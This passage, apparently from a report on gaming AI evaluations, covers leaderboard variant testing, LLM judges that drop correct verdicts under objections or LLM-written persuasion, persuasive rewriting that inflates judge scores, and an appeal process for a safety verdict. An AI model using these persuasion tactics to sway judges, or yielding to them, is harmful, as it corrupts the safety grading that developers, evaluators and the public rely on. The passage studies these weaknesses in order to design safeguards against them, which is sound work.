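The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. Singh and colleagues' simulation is weak evidence because their article gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test private variants and that it had helped Cohere test nine. Both sides have an interest in the answer,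 since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena runs it.

New votes remove the effect of luck, but a developer that tests 27 variants also learns which one voters like best. LMArena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best model. It is less useful to customers if the winning variant is good mainly at pleasing voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena as saying that Meta should have made this clearer. In a later post, Willison complained that LMArena's first reply to Singh and colleagues had not addressed the problem of developers hiding their lower scores.

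Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The leaderboard, now called Arena, chose milder rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer. But it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and once a public model's test has begun, nobody can stop it.

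In an appeal, the evaluator can fix the number of re-runs before anyone sees a result, then count and report all of them. If a pass requires three successes in five runs, a system that succeeds 30% of the time has a 16% chance of passing, while one that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99% chance. Five runs cost five times as much as one. Developers may also put off testing an early version if they know a bad score will be public. For early safety tests, publishing the number of attempts without the scores would be a reasonable compromise.

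### Talking an LLM judge out of a correct grade

LLM judges often give up correct answers when someone objects. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and picked out cases in which another model had answered differently. They then presented the other answer as an objection from a user. In roughly half of the cases the first answer was correct and the objection was wrong, and in the rest the objection was correct. For comparison, they also showed each model both answers side by side and asked it to judge between them. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

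| How the model saw the other answer | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31% | 56% |
| As an objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a bare assertion, such as "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |

Appeals to a judge this easy to persuade improve accuracy only if enough of the objections are right. Let *w* be the share of disputed grades that are wrong. When the objection comes with full reasoning, the judge corrects 0.66*w* of the disputed grades and changes 0.45(1 − *w*) of them from right to wrong. The corrections outnumber the new errors only if *w* is above about 40%. The threshold is 36% for side-by-side judging and 45% for a bare assertion.

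A developer gaming the process will dispute every failing grade, which lowers *w*. If all 260 developers in the earlier worked example appealed, only 31% of the disputed grades would be wrong, and a judge like this would do net harm even with the two answers side by side.

Newer models have the same weakness on harder cases. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta gave nine models 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether an answer was safe or whether a person had written a text. They then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. When a script falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, the judges changed between 19% and 71% of their verdicts, depending on the task. When another LLM wrote the objections and adapted them to the judge's replies, they changed between 62% and 91%. On tasks with known answers, 70% of the changes this LLM caused were away from the right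 answer, partly because a judge that starts out right can only change to a wrong answer.

The Meta researchers deliberately chose borderline cases. On an ordinary sample from one safety task, the rate at which scripted objections changed verdicts was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the LLM persuader was about as successful as it was on the borderline cases. Testing whether a judge gives the same verdict when a question is repeated or trivially reworded doesn't reveal how often it changes its verdicts under sustained pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts in that test, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but 44% under sustained pressure.

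An objection can raise a score without offering any evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review 100 conference papers, then answered the reviews with confident replies that contained nothing new. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 on a 0–10 scale, and none fell. The experiment didn't include replies with real evidence, so it doesn't show whether the models could tell a good reply from a bad one.

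Developers could also try to influence the judge before it grades. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that LLM judges gave flawed mathematical solutions higher scores when the solutions included persuasive language, and that warning the judges only partly helped. In *Review Arcade* (2026), superficial automated rewriting raised an LLM reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. A developer could train its model to write this way and would then have less need to appeal.

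Some recent models resist pressure well when the rules are clear. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) had nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude, help audit a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, and the auditors expected $1.95 million. The company gave two reasons for the gap, each accounting for $550,000, but had documents for only one, so the evidence supported $1.4 million. After each model gave its estimate, the company's finance chief called it too high but offered no new evidence. Across six such cases, none of the models gave way significantly. When the finance chief hinted at a job for the human auditor, nearly all the models reported it to someone more senior.

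The models in Wang's experiment had documents that established the correct figure and well-known professional standards to follow, but a judge deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful may have neither. Some of the models also moved towards a more cautious estimate, mostly when a partner or colleague in the audit firm asked them to. An evaluator's own staff could therefore persuade a judge to give a harsher verdict.

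The simplest safeguard is to re-grade disputed answers in a new session, without telling the judge the original grade or who is objecting. Kim and Khashabi's results support this, because side-by-side judging gave the largest net gain in accuracy. But a judge that never sees the developer's argument may overlook a real mistake, so the evaluator can have it grade the answer blind, then show it the argument and the evaluator's reply together before it decides. Allowing only one written objection also helps. In the Meta experiment, the false claim about three reviewers changed 32% of yes-or-no verdicts the first time and 44% after ten turns.

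A different judge may not share the first one's mistakes. *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which one company's model checks research by another company's AI agent. The checker can block work only by citing a written rule, and a person decides if a problem remains after three rounds. Dong and Chen warn that models from different companies may still share errors because they learn from much of the same text. They also found that two companies' models interpreted the same rules differently. Changing the judge can therefore change the standard, so an evaluator that switches judges for one developer may have to re-grade everyone else.

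People would still have to decide the hardest cases. An evaluator can find many of them cheaply by having several models judge the same answer and checking whether they disagree. The Meta researchers found that judges were most likely to change their verdicts on answers that had originally divided the nine models.

### Delaying the verdict

Some appeals are worth filing just to delay a verdict's effect. Keeping the verdict in force during the appeal removes this incentive, but it harms developers with sound systems. Suppose appeals take six weeks, and 80 developers with sound systems and 100 with deficient ones appeal. If the verdicts stay in force, customers lose a total of 480 weeks of access to sound systems. If an appeal suspends the verdict, deficient systems stay on the market for a total of 600 extra weeks. Suspension would also encourage more developers with deficient systems to appeal,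 and another 80 appeals from them would raise the total to 1,080 weeks.

Cutting appeals from six weeks to two would reduce these losses by two thirds under either rule. But a deadline can create new ways to game the process. If the verdict lapses when the reviewer is late, a developer can win by sending thousands of pages on the last day, but if it stands, the evaluator has little reason to hurry. The evaluator could limit the length of submissions, keep the verdict in force, and pay for a second reviewer to take over any late case.

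Even a two-week wait can be very damaging for a start-up with one product. A fast track would help when the logs are enough to decide the appeal, as when a grading script crashes before it checks any answers. An engineer could confirm the crash in a day, and the evaluator could lift the verdict at once.

### Withdrawing access or business

A developer can also put pressure on the evaluator outside the appeal, by refusing access to its next model or by shopping for a more lenient evaluator, as bond issuers do. Such pressure is hard to prove. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of Chatbot Arena's comparisons on a given day, while the highest figure for the smaller developer Reka was 3.3%. More appearances give a developer more data, but LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. The figures would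 be much the same if LMArena were favouring its most important suppliers, so it's impossible to tell from them which explanation is right.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The waiting periods would shrink the supply of experts, but Brundage and colleagues also want the number of auditors to grow quickly.

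A contract can also make it harder for a developer to withdraw quietly. The developer could pay the full fee before the test and agree that the evaluator will publish either a verdict or the date the developer withdrew. Some developers would refuse to take part on these terms, which is a serious drawback as long as testing is voluntary.

### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A developer can use a lawsuit to pressure an evaluator even if its case is weak. Suppose a report will cost a developer $50 million in sales, and a lawsuit against the nonprofit that wrote it would cost each side $2 million. Even a 5% chance of getting the report withdrawn is worth $2.5 million to the developer, which is more than it would spend on the lawsuit. In the US each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the nonprofit would lose $2 million even if it won, and it might withdraw a correct report to avoid the expense.

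A safe harbour as broad as the one in the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would remove most of this pressure, but it would also protect an evaluator that tests an outdated version of a start-up's model, ignores the start-up's emails and publishes a fail. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only auditors who follow established best practices, which seems better if a judge can check the conditions quickly. For example, the law could protect an evaluator that kept its logs, disclosed its conflicts of interest, showed the developer a draft and answered objections on time. If protection depended on the verdict being right, an evaluator would need a full trial to find out whether it was protected.

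An evaluator could still follow every step and get the answer wrong. The developer should then at least get a free re-test and a correction as prominent as the original report, and evaluators could carry insurance for larger losses. The conditions would have to be lighter for academics and journalists who test public products, because many of them couldn't afford a formal appeal process.

### One disputed safety verdict, from notice to public record

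Suppose a safety standard allows a chatbot to give harmful answers to at most 10 of 200 dangerous requests. An evaluator tests a new model, an LLM judge marks 18 answers as harmful, and the model fails. The evaluator and the developer have already signed a contract that sets the deadlines, the number of re-runs and the rules for publication. The developer has paid in full, and an outside body will choose the reviewers for any appeal.

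On day 1 the evaluator sends the developer a notice with the draft verdict, the model version and settings, and the number of harmful answers on each subject. The developer has a week to point out factual errors and confidential information. It also appoints two experts who play no part in training its models. They read the 18 requests and answers, along with the judge's reasons, on the evaluator's computers. They can describe any mistakes to the developer but can't copy the requests.

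On day 8, the evaluator publishes the failing result with a note that the developer disputes it. The developer can't release the model during the appeal.

The developer submits its one written objection on day 15. In it, the developer points out that the evaluator left the model's safety filter off for a batch of 20 requests, which produced 3 of the 18 answers judged harmful. It also argues that the judge mistook ordinary safety advice for harmful help in 9 other answers. It doesn't dispute the remaining 6.

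The evaluator quickly confirms from the logs that the filter was off, then repeats all 20 requests five times with the filter on, including the 17 that the model had handled safely. Two reviewers who had no part in the original test grade the new answers and find 5 harmful ones in 100 attempts. That is an average of one per run, so the batch now adds 1 to the total instead of 3.

The evaluator then mixes the 9 disputed answers with the 6 undisputed harmful answers and 25 random answers that the judge passed. The same reviewers grade them all without knowing which ones the developer disputes or how the judge graded them. They grade separately, read the developer's argument and the evaluator's reply together, and then agree on final grades. They find that 6 of the 9 disputed answers are harmless and that the 6 undisputed ones are harmful. The total falls to 10, which would be a pass.

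But they also find a harmful answer among the 25 that the judge passed. Under the contract, they must then grade the other 140 passes outside the repeated batch, and they find 3 more. The final total is 14, so the fail stands. If the reviewers had looked only at the answers the developer disputed, the model would have wrongly passed.

The reviewers finish by their deadline, day 36. Each has graded 280 answers, which takes about 47 hours at ten minutes per answer. That much work is reasonable for a verdict that blocks a release, but it would be excessive for most leaderboard scores.

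The developer improves its filter and asks for another test. The evaluator retires the 18 requests that the developer's experts saw and uses a sealed set of 200 new ones. The public record lists this as a second attempt, whatever the result. It also gives the original and final totals from the first attempt, the reviewers' reasons for accepting or rejecting each objection, any financial ties between the parties, and any redactions the developer requested. The dangerous requests and answers stay out of the record, but the evaluator keeps them in tamper-proof storage in case a court or another auditor needs to check the decision.
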